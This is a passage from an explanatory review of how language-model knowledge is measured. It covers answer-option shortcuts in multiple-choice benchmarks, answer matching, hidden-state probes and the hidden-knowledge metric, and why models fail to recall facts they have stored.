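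The same question can be answered without the calculation because "0" is the only option without a unit. In a biology question from the same benchmark, the correct option is far longer than the rest. To measure how common such cues are, Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on questions it hadn't trained on.

| Benchmark | Random guessing | Options only |
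|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA, second version | 50% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |

Some of these successes are lucky guesses. If the classifier guessed at random wherever it found no cue, it found one in about 19% of MMLU questions and 34% of MMLU-Pro questions. MMLU-Pro has ten options instead of four to make it harder, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options, and machine-written options seem easier to tell from the right one. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag selected to reduce such shortcuts, yet the classifier did better on it (87%) than on the full set. The biology questions in WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, also contain shortcuts.

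A trained classifier shows that cues exist, but not that a model under test relies on them. Without that training, Qwen3-4B got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Stronger models can use the cues without training. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, took 11,990 questions from an official exam for Ukrainian judges and removed those that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer from the options. On the remaining 8,128, Haiku scored 20.4% without the question, which is below chance. GPT-5.6, which was not used for the filtering, scored 51.5%.

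A high options-only score can also come from favoring one answer position. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% without the questions. However, it answered A 92% of the time, and A was correct more often than any other letter. Ovcharov separated the two effects by moving the correct answer to each position in turn, so that a model that ignores the content averages exactly 25%. After this correction, four of eighteen models still beat chance by 8 to 27 points, and the rest by at most 3.

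Those four models weren't necessarily cheating, because the options in the Ukrainian exam are complete legal statements. For a question about what a child under 14 may do independently, one option is to carry out "minor" everyday transactions and another is to carry out "various" ones. A model that picks "minor" without seeing the question may have learned the wording of the civil code. That would show that it can recognize the law, but not that it could state the rule when asked. When Ovcharov ran the same test on LEXam, a law benchmark whose options are pointers such as "i and iii", models scored at chance, because those options have no legal content.

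Multiple-choice scores also depend on when the model sees the options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) compared five ways of presenting questions. Multiple choice remained a good guide to free-text performance if the model reasoned before seeing the options. Large models that could reason after seeing them tended to score well above their free-text results.

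### Comparing each method with written answers

Chandak and colleagues propose replacing multiple-choice tests with answer matching, in which the model answers freely and a second model grades its answer against a reference answer. The second model only has to recognize a paraphrase, which is easier than solving the problem.

They measured how well each method agrees with the true grade of a written answer, using a statistic called Scott's π:

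π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of questions on which the method and the true grade agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each marks an answer correct. A π of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. A rule-based program supplied the true grades for Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems.

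| Method | π |
|---|---|
| A second model compares the written answer with the reference | 0.97–0.98 |
| A second model judges the written answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| The tested model judges each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |

Even a matcher with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. In about 85% of the errors under ordinary multiple choice, the model got the question right with options and wrong without them. The figure for cloze scoring is very low partly because the prompt changed. The tester scored a bare answer straight after the question, while the written answers followed a worked solution.

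MATH answers are numbers and formulas, so Chandak and colleagues also tested GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro. For each benchmark, two of them independently graded about 800 written answers from four models by hand, using the reference answers. The grading methods ranked in a similar order to their order on MATH. Matching agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, judges without a reference answer did worse, and multiple choice did worse still.

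Removing the options lowered scores on GPQA-Diamond by more than 20 points, leaving the best of 17 models at about 60%. It also changed the rankings. Gemma 3 27B and a distilled version of DeepSeek's R1 ranked lower on MMLU-Pro, Llama 4 Scout and WizardLM ranked lower on GPQA-Diamond, and smaller commercial models such as GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked higher. These results cover only questions that make sense without options and have a single correct answer: 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 of the 198 in GPQA-Diamond. This restriction excluded many questions in law, history and psychology. Chandak and colleagues also did not test whether the matcher would wrongly accept vague answers or several answers at once.

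A newer comparison found a similar drop in scores but no change in ranking. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots about the day's news with and without five answer options. Accuracy over 850 pairs of answers was 86.9% with options and 70–71% without. The gap ranged from 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini, but all three models that graded the answers ranked the chatbots in the same order as multiple choice did. The chatbots' scores were already far apart, from 69% to 96% in the main test, and the weakest lost the most, which would tend to preserve the order; models with similar scores can change places more easily. The chatbots could also search the web, so the drop reflects what they could find as well as what they had stored.

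### Why multiple choice can understate knowledge

Multiple-choice scores can understate what a model can say unaided, most clearly in base models. A small base model may complete "*The Origin of Species* was written by" correctly but be unable to link the name to the letter B. Qian and colleagues looked for set-ups in which scores rise during training, are clearly above chance and rank the models consistently. For 13 Finnish and Norwegian models with 2 billion parameters, cloze scoring did better in 76% of comparisons between set-ups that differed only in format, and lettered scoring did better in 20%. For three multilingual models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, tested in the same two languages, the figures were 61% and 38%. At both sizes, prompts with five worked examples did better than prompts with none.

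Normalization mattered less. For the small models, dividing by the number of characters was slightly better, winning 55% of its comparisons. Prior correction was best at separating those models from chance but worst at tracking their progress, and for the larger models it was no longer best at separating them from chance either. These tests measure whether a score is steady and sensitive. Qian and colleagues point out that a set-up can pass them and still not be the most valid measure of ability.

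Position bias can make a model seem to know less than it does, as well as more. A model that favors option A will miss some questions whose correct answer is another option, including some it could have answered in writing. Ovcharov cites earlier work that found such preferences in 20 models and traced them to extra probability on the label tokens themselves. Shuffling the options and averaging over several orders reduces the effect.

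Reading only the first token causes another problem with chat models. If a model would begin its reply with "The answer is B", the tester is comparing the small probabilities left over for A, B, C and D. The most probable of those letters may not be the one the model goes on to write. *Beyond Probabilities* (Lyu, Wu and Aji, 2024) found that predictions based on probabilities matched the models' generated answers poorly. The remedy is to let the model finish its reply and then take its choice from the text.

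Options can also mislead a model that reasons well without them. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) removed the options from HiToM, a test of what characters in a story believe about one another's beliefs, and reasoning models improved substantially. With options, they had often stopped deducing the answer step by step and looked for reasons to support one choice or another. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B fell from 55.7% to 51.0% when the options were removed. Raman and colleagues had found that large reasoning models did better with options, so whether options help or hurt probably depends on the task.

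### Why formats can agree about models and disagree about questions

There is also good evidence in favor of multiple-choice tests. In *From Understanding to Generation*, Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025) took four tasks that normally require writing (mathematics, code, trivia and reading comprehension) and added wrong answers to make multiple-choice versions. They used length-normalized cloze scoring on eight base models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, at several points in training. As a model trained, its multiple-choice and written scores rose and fell together, with average correlations of 0.71 to 0.87 depending on the task. The two formats also ranked the models similarly, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.90. The multiple-choice versions ran more than 35 times as fast on average.

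Multiple-choice scores had to include the wrong options to track written answers. When Hangya and colleagues scored only the correct answer's likelihood, its correlation with written trivia answers during training was −0.58. This seems to conflict with Qian and colleagues, who found the correct answer's probability the most informative metric for small models. But Qian and colleagues were looking for a steady signal during training, not agreement with written answers. They also averaged probabilities, whereas Hangya and colleagues added up log-likelihoods, which very unlikely answers can dominate. If one answer's probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the sum of log-likelihoods drops by 4.6, while the average probability hardly changes.

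Multiple-choice and written scores can correlate highly across models even when the two formats disagree on many individual questions, because the correlation uses only each model's totals. Suppose three models answer 50, 60 and 70 of 100 questions correctly when given options, and 30, 40 and 50 when they must write the answer. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly. But if the strongest model's success on a question in one format were unrelated to its success in the other, it would get 35 questions right in both formats, 35 only with options, 15 only in writing and 15 in neither, so the formats would disagree on half the questions.

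Two results show that this can happen in practice. On MATH, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was about 50% when it judged each option separately and about 52% with answer matching, but a π of 0.43 at that level means that the two methods gave different verdicts on about 28% of the questions. Hangya and colleagues found that, during training, scores on written trivia questions correlated almost as strongly with MMLU scores (0.85) as with scores on a multiple-choice version of the same trivia questions (0.87). MMLU is a separate set of questions, and its scores follow the trivia scores because more training improves both.

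*LongAudioSpan* (2026) compared the formats question by question, for five closed models answering questions about long recordings. In 19% of cases, a model was right only with options, and in 6%, only without them. It was right both ways in 21% and wrong both ways in 15%. In the remaining 39%, the written answer earned partial credit. When a model's written answer to a question it got right with options was compared with its written answer to one it got wrong, the first scored higher only 65% of the time. That figure would be 50% if the multiple-choice result carried no information about the written score. On one question, all five models gave the right summary in their own words, but four then chose a more dramatic wrong option over that same summary.

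## Can a probe find facts that the model's answers miss?

Likelihoods, multiple choice and written answers are all ways to test a model by its output. A probe instead uses the hidden states that come before the output, and it sometimes ranks the right answer first when the model almost never writes it. Before calling that knowledge, a tester has to rule out other cues the probe could have learned and check that the output didn't already contain the same information.

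### How a correctness probe works

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer produces a hidden state for every token. To build a correctness probe, a tester records the hidden state *h* at one layer and token position for each pair of question and candidate answer. The usual probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in *h* by a weight, adds up the results with a constant *b*, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

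probe score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts the probe's weights *w* and constant so that correct answers score near 1 and wrong ones near 0, while the language model stays unchanged. Researchers usually report the probe's success on new questions as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct item scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

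What the probe learns depends on its training pairs, and Gekhman and colleagues describe two common ways of building them that can go wrong. If the tester makes up the wrong answers, the model will usually find them improbable, and the probe can succeed by detecting likelihood instead of correctness. If the tester labels whatever the model answers, most of the correct examples come from questions the model knows and most of the wrong ones from questions it doesn't. The probe may then learn to recognize known questions, which doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same question. Gekhman and colleagues therefore trained the probe on 2,000 questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding. They paired each correct answer with a wrong answer to the same question, sampled at a temperature of 2.

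A probe can decode information that doesn't affect what the model writes. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained two probes on the same hidden states, one to predict the right option and one to predict the option the model would choose. The second probe was often more than 90% accurate, and the two sometimes predicted different options. To learn whether the model uses a piece of information, a researcher has to alter the hidden state and see whether the output changes.

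Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, did this for the first token of an answer, using 500 factual questions and eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In 27–31% of the cases where a model gave some other token a higher probability, a trained probe scored the right token above a set of up to eight decoys. A probe of the same design trained on random labels did so in 10–15% of cases, so the training procedure explains only part of the result. Ruscio and Thompson then removed the component of the hidden state that pointed to the right token. This cut the token's odds against its main rival by a factor of roughly 4 to 33, depending on the model, while a random change of the same size had almost no effect. The model was therefore using the information to some extent, although they say the selection of cases for this test still needs checking.

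However, the model was no closer to writing the correct answer when that answer could be decoded. Ruscio and Thompson raised support for the correct answer's first token to the level typical of the model's own successes. The token then became the top choice in 83–92% of all failures, but in only 74–90% of those where the answer was decodable. The full answer came out right in only 30–38% of failures, because the edit fixed only the first token.

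### Knowledge as a ranking

In the definition by Gekhman and colleagues, the scoring method is a function *S*, which can be anything that uses the model to score an answer *a* to a question *q*. The tester lists the correct answers and the plausible wrong ones, forms every pair of one correct and one wrong answer, and computes

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs)

The full definition averages K over different wordings of the question. A stricter version, K\*, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise.

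Scoring functions are external if they use only the model's output probabilities, and internal if they can also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal function gives a higher average K than every external one, by more than chance would explain.

One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW also makes an engine called the B58. The table gives the scores from Gemma 2 9B. P(True) is the probability of the "correct" label when a separate prompt proposes an answer and asks the model to label it correct or incorrect.

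| Answer | Likelihood | Length-normalized | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| Volvo Buses (correct) | ≈0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | ≈0 | 0.041 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | 3/8 = 0.375 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 5/8 = 0.625 | 8/8 = 1 |

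Two correct and four wrong answers make eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. By likelihood, "Volvo" scores higher than every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none, so K is 3/8. Under P(True), "Volvo Buses" ties with "BMW Group", and a tie counts as a failure. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, so its K is 1 even though its highest score is only 0.465, because K depends only on the order of the scores. A pass mark of 0.5 would have rejected all six answers.

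K is close to an AUC computed separately for each question, so differences in difficulty between questions can't inflate it. A probe that could only tell easy questions from hard ones would give every answer to a question the same score, so every pair would tie and its K would be 0.

### The evidence for hidden knowledge

The study covered four kinds of fact: whom a person married, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician and who wrote a book. Gekhman and colleagues chose these because the answers are hard to guess and leave little room for dispute. They tested about 1,700 questions on each of three open, instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each question they took one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at a temperature of 1, and used a different model, Qwen2.5 14B, to judge which were correct. The dataset's own answer didn't come up on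 64% of questions, so they added it by hand. They dropped the roughly 8% of questions on which every sample was correct.

The probe's average K was higher than that of the best external score in all 12 combinations of model and kind of fact. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For example, if the best external K were 0.5, a 40% gap would put the probe at 0.7. P(True) was the best external score every time. Much as in multiple choice, the models could often recognize an answer they were unlikely to write.

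On 56% of questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. Most surprisingly, on 9% of all questions the probe ranked the dataset's answer above every wrong candidate, although the model had never produced it. A stricter count includes only questions where no correct answer appeared in any wording and the dataset's answer had a likelihood below 0.01. This lowers the figure to 7.2%, or about one in eight of the questions with no correct sample. Luck can't explain this, because a random ranking would rarely put the right answer first when the judge's tallies for the marriage questions work out at more than 200 distinct answers per question.

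"Never sampled" applies to one prompt, an instruction to reply with only the answer. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that letting a model reason first produces correct answers that are otherwise effectively unreachable, even on simple factual questions. This fits the recall failures that Calderon and colleagues found in written answers. The 9% figure also counts questions whether or not P(True) failed on them, so the model might have endorsed some of these answers if a user had suggested them.

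Better ranking brought only a small practical gain. Gekhman and colleagues used each score to pick one answer from the 1,000 samples:

| Method of choosing | Correct, average of three models |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most common sample | 22.0% |
| Highest likelihood | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, right answer added if missing | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

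The probe beat likelihood by 1.4 points. A scoring function can order most pairs correctly and still get the question wrong by ranking one wrong answer first. Adding the missing correct answers gained another 8 points, but a user who doesn't already know the right answer can't add it.

### A model that always answers YES

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already present in the model's output probabilities. They gave Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 logic problems, in which it had to answer YES or NO to whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half the conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. The model answered YES to all 1,200, so its accuracy was 50%.

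Villuri and colleagues trained a probe on the same model's hidden states to separate valid from invalid conclusions. The probe reached an AUC of 0.964 on logical structures left out of its training, compared with only 0.759 for word overlap between premises and conclusion. The hidden states contained most of the information needed for the task, even though the model's answers showed no ability to do it.

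They then looked at the output margin, the raw score of YES minus the raw score of NO, which requires no probe or training. It separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887, which is 83% of the probe's improvement over guessing. Valid conclusions tended to have higher margins, but every margin was above zero, so greedy decoding between the two words would always give YES. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

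Suppose the model answers YES to both a valid conclusion with a margin of 3.5 and an invalid one with a margin of 2.4. Counting an answer as YES only when the margin exceeds 2.93, the threshold that Villuri and colleagues fitted, makes both verdicts correct. This threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, again on structures not used in the fitting. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and required knowing only that half the conclusions were valid. Putting four worked examples in the prompt instead brought the average margin almost exactly to zero, mostly preserved the ranking of the problems, and raised accuracy to 81.4%. Letting the model reason at length gave 90.2%, more than any threshold achieved, so reasoning probably did more than recenter the margin.

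Larger models in the same family had almost no gap left between margin and probe.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUC of the output margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy after threshold correction | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 8B model's written answers were less accurate than the 4B model's because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Reading the margin avoids this formatting problem.

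Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases in which a model's answers carry no information.

| Case | Output margin | Probe | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Separates right from wrong | Separates them | Moving the threshold, or worked examples |
| Concealed | Near chance | Separates them | Access to hidden states |
| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | Nothing that a linear probe can supply |

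On the logic problems, the 0.6B model is mainly miscalibrated, with a small concealed part equal to the difference between 0.887 and 0.964. "Absent" means only that a linear probe finds nothing, and a more flexible probe might find something.

To check that the probe doesn't always show a gap, they built a maze task in which an ant moves around a grid and the model judges a statement of where it ends up. Every wrong position was the correct endpoint of another path with the same number of moves, so the statement alone couldn't reveal whether it was true. On paths of four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, which they class as absent. On paths of two or three moves, the scores were 0.587 and 0.704. The logic problems lacked this safeguard, and a probe that saw a conclusion without its premises still scored 0.817, presumably because many of the altered statements were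 less plausible in themselves.

Some failures fit none of the three cases. When the answer labels were "A" and "B" instead of meaningful words, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 under one ordering. The ranking was almost perfectly reversed, which changing the threshold can't fix.

Villuri and colleagues also criticize the more common experiment, in which a model writes an answer and a probe predicts whether it is right. They had models write the conclusions themselves and trained a simple classifier on ten visible features of the text, such as length, format and completeness. When answers were graded by a keyword rule, the text classifier scored 0.870 and the probe 0.856. With more careful labels from two other language models, the text classifier led by 12 to 13 points for the 4B model. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, so the errors could be detected from the text without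 examining the network's internals.

### Does a threshold explain the 40% gap?

A constant offset cannot lower K. If every answer's score rises by the same amount *c*, then

S(q, a) + c > S(q, ã) + c exactly when S(q, a) > S(q, ã)

where *a* is a correct answer and *ã* a wrong one. The order within the question stays the same, even if *c* differs from one question to the next. A model that called every proposed answer correct could still have a K of 1 under P(True), provided that it called the right ones correct with slightly more confidence.

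Gekhman and colleagues had already made the comparison that Villuri and colleagues recommend. They computed P(True) from the scores of two labels, so it ranks answers in the same order as the margin between those labels, apart from rounding. The probe still beat P(True) in all 12 combinations, on models about as large as the one for which Villuri and colleagues found a gap of only 0.008. The tasks may explain the difference. The logic problems included everything the model needed in the prompt, whereas a question about a musician's record label depends on a fact stored in the weights.

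But an offset that varies from answer to answer can change the ranking. Suppose a model is more likely to call a proposed answer correct when the name is familiar. "BMW" then gains more than "Volvo Buses", and K falls. This is a learned prior, and a tester may be able to estimate and subtract it without seeing any hidden states, as prior correction does for likelihoods in multiple choice. None of the three external scores in the study had such a correction. The study's definition compares the probe with every possible external score, but an experiment can only try a few. A better external score would shrink the measured gap, while a better probe would widen it.

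The probe also had an advantage over the external scores because it was trained on 2,000 labeled questions. Every correct example matched the dataset's own answer, and every wrong one came from high-temperature sampling, which can produce oddly worded text. The never-sampled answers added by hand at test time came from the same dataset, so a probe that had learned to favor names written in the dataset's style would have scored them higher. Some answers may also appear in both training and test. The researchers removed training questions that appeared in the test, but a large record label can be the right answer to many questions.

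These cues probably don't fully explain the result. Wrong candidates such as "BMW" are also cleanly written company names, so style alone would rarely single out the right answer from a long list. The probe also can't have relied mainly on likelihood. Its correct training examples were the model's own greedy answers, which could have taught it to score likely answers higher, but then it would have given a very low rank to an answer the model never sampled.

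### What other controls have found

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 methods of detecting false answers on six datasets. In four, the dataset's creators supplied the right and wrong answers, and a simple measure of text similarity reached an AUC of 0.69–0.98 without using a model. In the other two, models wrote the answers freely, and the same measure did no better than chance. Probes trained on labeled examples reached an AUC of 0.91 on one of these two, but no method exceeded 0.57 on the other. The text measure was crude, so its failure doesn't rule out that the probes used other cues in the text, such as length or completeness.

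A stronger comparison also trains a classifier on the model's outputs. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined the answer's text, its format, token probabilities, agreement between samples and the prompt into one predictor of errors, then measured how much hidden states added. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, hidden states raised the AUC by about 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.04 for a Llama model. When the models had to supply identification codes for security weaknesses and attack techniques, the gain was 0.004 or less. Hidden states had little room to improve predictions on this second task, because the text of the code alone predicted errors with an AUC of 0.98. The task also counted any existing code as correct, even if it was the wrong one for the question, so it tested only whether the models invented codes.

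In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used probes that read only the question to test whether a model's own hidden states predict its errors better than another model's do. Across full test sets, a model's own states gave no consistent advantage, since the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions. On the factual questions where two models differed, probes on a model's own states did better, closing about 5% of the gap between the best probe on another model's states and a perfect score. The researchers found no such advantage in mathematics. The factual result is evidence of something specific to each model's memory, but the effect is small.

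These three studies compared items across different questions, so their small or absent gains don't directly contradict a 40% gap in ranking answers within a question. The same applies to *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025), which found that much of the apparent success of error prediction comes from features of the question. Those features can't inflate K, because K compares candidate answers to the same question.

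*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports a more troubling result for K. Hidden states mainly reflected whether a model was recalling something it had stored, not whether the answer was true. When a misleading association caused an error, the hidden states looked much like those for correct answers. Answering "BMW" to the question about the B58 seems to be this kind of error. The probe was still right there, but one example doesn't show how often a probe succeeds on such errors.

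Output probabilities can also reveal facts missing from the model's chosen answer. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, found that when models answered wrongly or said they were unsure, the correct answer was often among the high-probability candidates. A tester with access to token probabilities could therefore find such facts without a probe.

### Which tests would decide

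Repeating the ranking study with three classifiers trained on the same 2,000 questions could separate these explanations. The first would use only the text of the question and answer, the second would combine all the external scores and correct for familiar names, and the third would be the original probe. If the text classifier matched the probe's K, the gap would come from surface cues and priors. If only the combined external classifier matched it, the information would be real but already available in the output. If the probe beat both, hidden knowledge would remain the best explanation.

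The never-sampled answers need a different check, which could follow the design of the maze task. For each question, the tester would add wrong options that are the right answers to other questions of the same kind. If the question asks for an author, the added names would have the same source and style as the true answer, and the tester could choose only names that the model had also never sampled. Style alone would then not lead a probe to score the true author higher.

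Even a probe that passed both tests might be combining general clues, such as matching a name to the language of a book's title. *LUMOS* (2026) points out that studies of model knowledge rarely check what the model saw in training. A researcher could settle this by inventing facts that nobody could guess, such as marriages between fictional people, and training only one of two copies of a model on them. If the names were assigned at random, a probe on the copy that hadn't seen them should order about half the pairs correctly. If a probe on the trained copy did much better than that, and better than every external score, that copy would have hidden knowledge of the invented marriages.

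## Why does a model fail to state a fact it has stored?

A model may answer wrongly because it never learned the fact, or because it learned the fact but the question didn't elicit it. A tester who sees only text can try to tell these apart by asking in another context, letting the model reason, supplying part of the answer, or giving the whole answer and asking whether it is correct. Each method gives the model something the original question didn't, so a correct reply may come partly from the prompt.

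### Empty shelves and lost keys

Calderon and colleagues at Google Research compare a fact the model hasn't stored to an empty shelf, and a stored fact it can't recall to a lost key. A Google blog post from August 2026 presents the same work to a wider audience.

One of their facts, all drawn from Wikipedia, is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again. To test storage, which they call "encoding", they show the model the start of the band's Wikipedia page, cut off just before Paterson's name, and either have it continue the text or ask it for the name. The fact counts as stored if the model succeeds once. To test knowledge, they remove the page and ask for the bassist in two wordings and for the band in two more. The model has to answer all four questions correctly.

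The study tested 13 models for storage without reasoning, and for knowledge both with and without reasoning. It used the results to sort each fact into one of five profiles, and the table gives the share of facts in each.

| Profile | Meaning | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | Not stored, not known | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |
| Recall failure | Stored, not known even with reasoning | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
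| Direct recall | Stored, known without reasoning | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with reasoning | Stored, known only with reasoning | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Inference without encoding | Not stored, known only with reasoning | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The first two rows are the facts a model didn't know even with reasoning. Failed recall accounts for 87% of them in Gemini 3 Pro, 75% in GPT-5 and 58% in Gemma 3 27B, but only 13% in Gemma 3 1B. From the smallest Gemma model to the largest, storage failures fell from 85% to 23% of all facts, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Some of that rise occurs because the larger model stores more facts, and a model can only fail to recall facts it has stored.

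Popularity affects recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-viewed fifth and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Even the rare facts came from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training data, so the storage figures may not apply to facts from obscure technical reports.

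The storage test also gives the model a lot of help. From the opening of the Love and Money page, the model can see that the missing person is a bassist who was in a Glasgow band in 1985. Calderon and colleagues had another model discard facts that seemed easy to guess, and they required most of the gradable replies to be right, so guesses that varied between replies would fail. With the pass mark raised from 50% to 99%, the strongest models still passed on nearly all the facts. But a model that repeats the same correct guess would pass at any threshold, and larger models probably guess better, which would look like better storage. Running the same test on pages about events after a model's training would show how often guessing succeeds.

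### Facts learned in one direction

Suppose a model trains on the sentence "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk." Training on this sentence raises the probability of "the Boardwalk" after "Oasis played their first gig at", but it doesn't train the model to produce "Oasis" after a mention of the Boardwalk. The model can therefore learn to answer "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" without learning to answer "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?" Berglund and colleagues documented this failure in 2024 and called it the "reversal curse".

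GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question asked for whatever the Wikipedia page mentioned second, and 74% when it asked for whatever came first (the reverse direction). Of the facts that counted as unknown without reasoning, the larger models failed to recall 40–50% only in the reverse direction and 15–30% in both directions. The models can therefore state most of these facts if the tester asks in the right direction.

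In multiple choice, 9 of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the link in both directions and fail only at recall. But because the options put "Oasis" in the prompt, a model could instead start from that name and check whether it leads to the Boardwalk, which is the direction it learned. Success would then show that the model has stored the fact, but not that it has stored it in both directions.

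### What reasoning adds

Reasoning might work partly in the same way. *Thinking to Recall* found that models' reasoning on factual questions rarely contains step-by-step deductions and often lists candidate answers or related facts. A model that writes down "Oasis" as a candidate can then check it in the direction it learned. Consistent with this, reasoning raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, narrowing the gap from 9 points to 2.

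In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues had classed as stored but not known, and less than 20% of those that had failed the storage tests. These models also gave correct answers more consistently when they reasoned, so the gain can't come only from more varied guesses. In the Gemma models, which were prompted rather than trained to reason, reasoning made it more likely that at least one of eight replies was right but less likely that nearly all of them were.

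*Thinking to Recall* used models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, and drew up to 100 answers per question. Reasoning raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer for all three models on both sets of questions, and sometimes nearly doubled it. To find out why, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Single-try accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on questions built from templates. A single copy helped less, so the extra computation matters even when the text is meaningless. But on SimpleQA-Verified, results got worse beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler, and no amount of it matched real reasoning.

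The rest of the gain from reasoning comes from its content. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name, but it answered correctly after listing the kings in order. The researchers extracted such facts from the reasoning, removed statements that directly answered the question, and gave the model the remaining facts with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain, while filler of similar length did much worse. However, the right name could still appear among the remaining facts, so some of the benefit may come from seeing it there.

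A model's final answer is less often correct when its reasoning contains a false fact. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when every checkable fact in the reasoning was correct, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. Part of this difference arises because harder questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained between replies to the same question.

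### Right answers below the top

When a model answers without reasoning first, it may give the right answer a slightly lower probability than a wrong one. Tao and colleagues describe a model that names Seattle as the capital of Washington state but also gives Olympia a high probability. They measure this with Hits@k, the share of questions for which one of the model's *k* most probable tokens matches the correct answer. On questions from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, Llama-3-8B scored 17.2% with *k* = 1. For *k* = 5, the paper's text gives 57.9%, but its detailed results give 48.3% for the most popular subjects and 36.9% for the least popular. With *k* = 100, the score for popular subjects was 90.5%.

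These figures overstate what the model has stored, because a token counts as a match if it shares any three consecutive letters with the answer. "Utopia" would count as a match for "Olympia". Among 100 tokens, some will match by accident, and Tao and colleagues give no estimate of how many. The smallest model they tested, Qwen2-1.5B, answered 1.2% of the popular DBpedia questions correctly but scored 75.3% with *k* = 100. Scoring each model's tokens against the answers to other questions would show how much of this score is due to chance.

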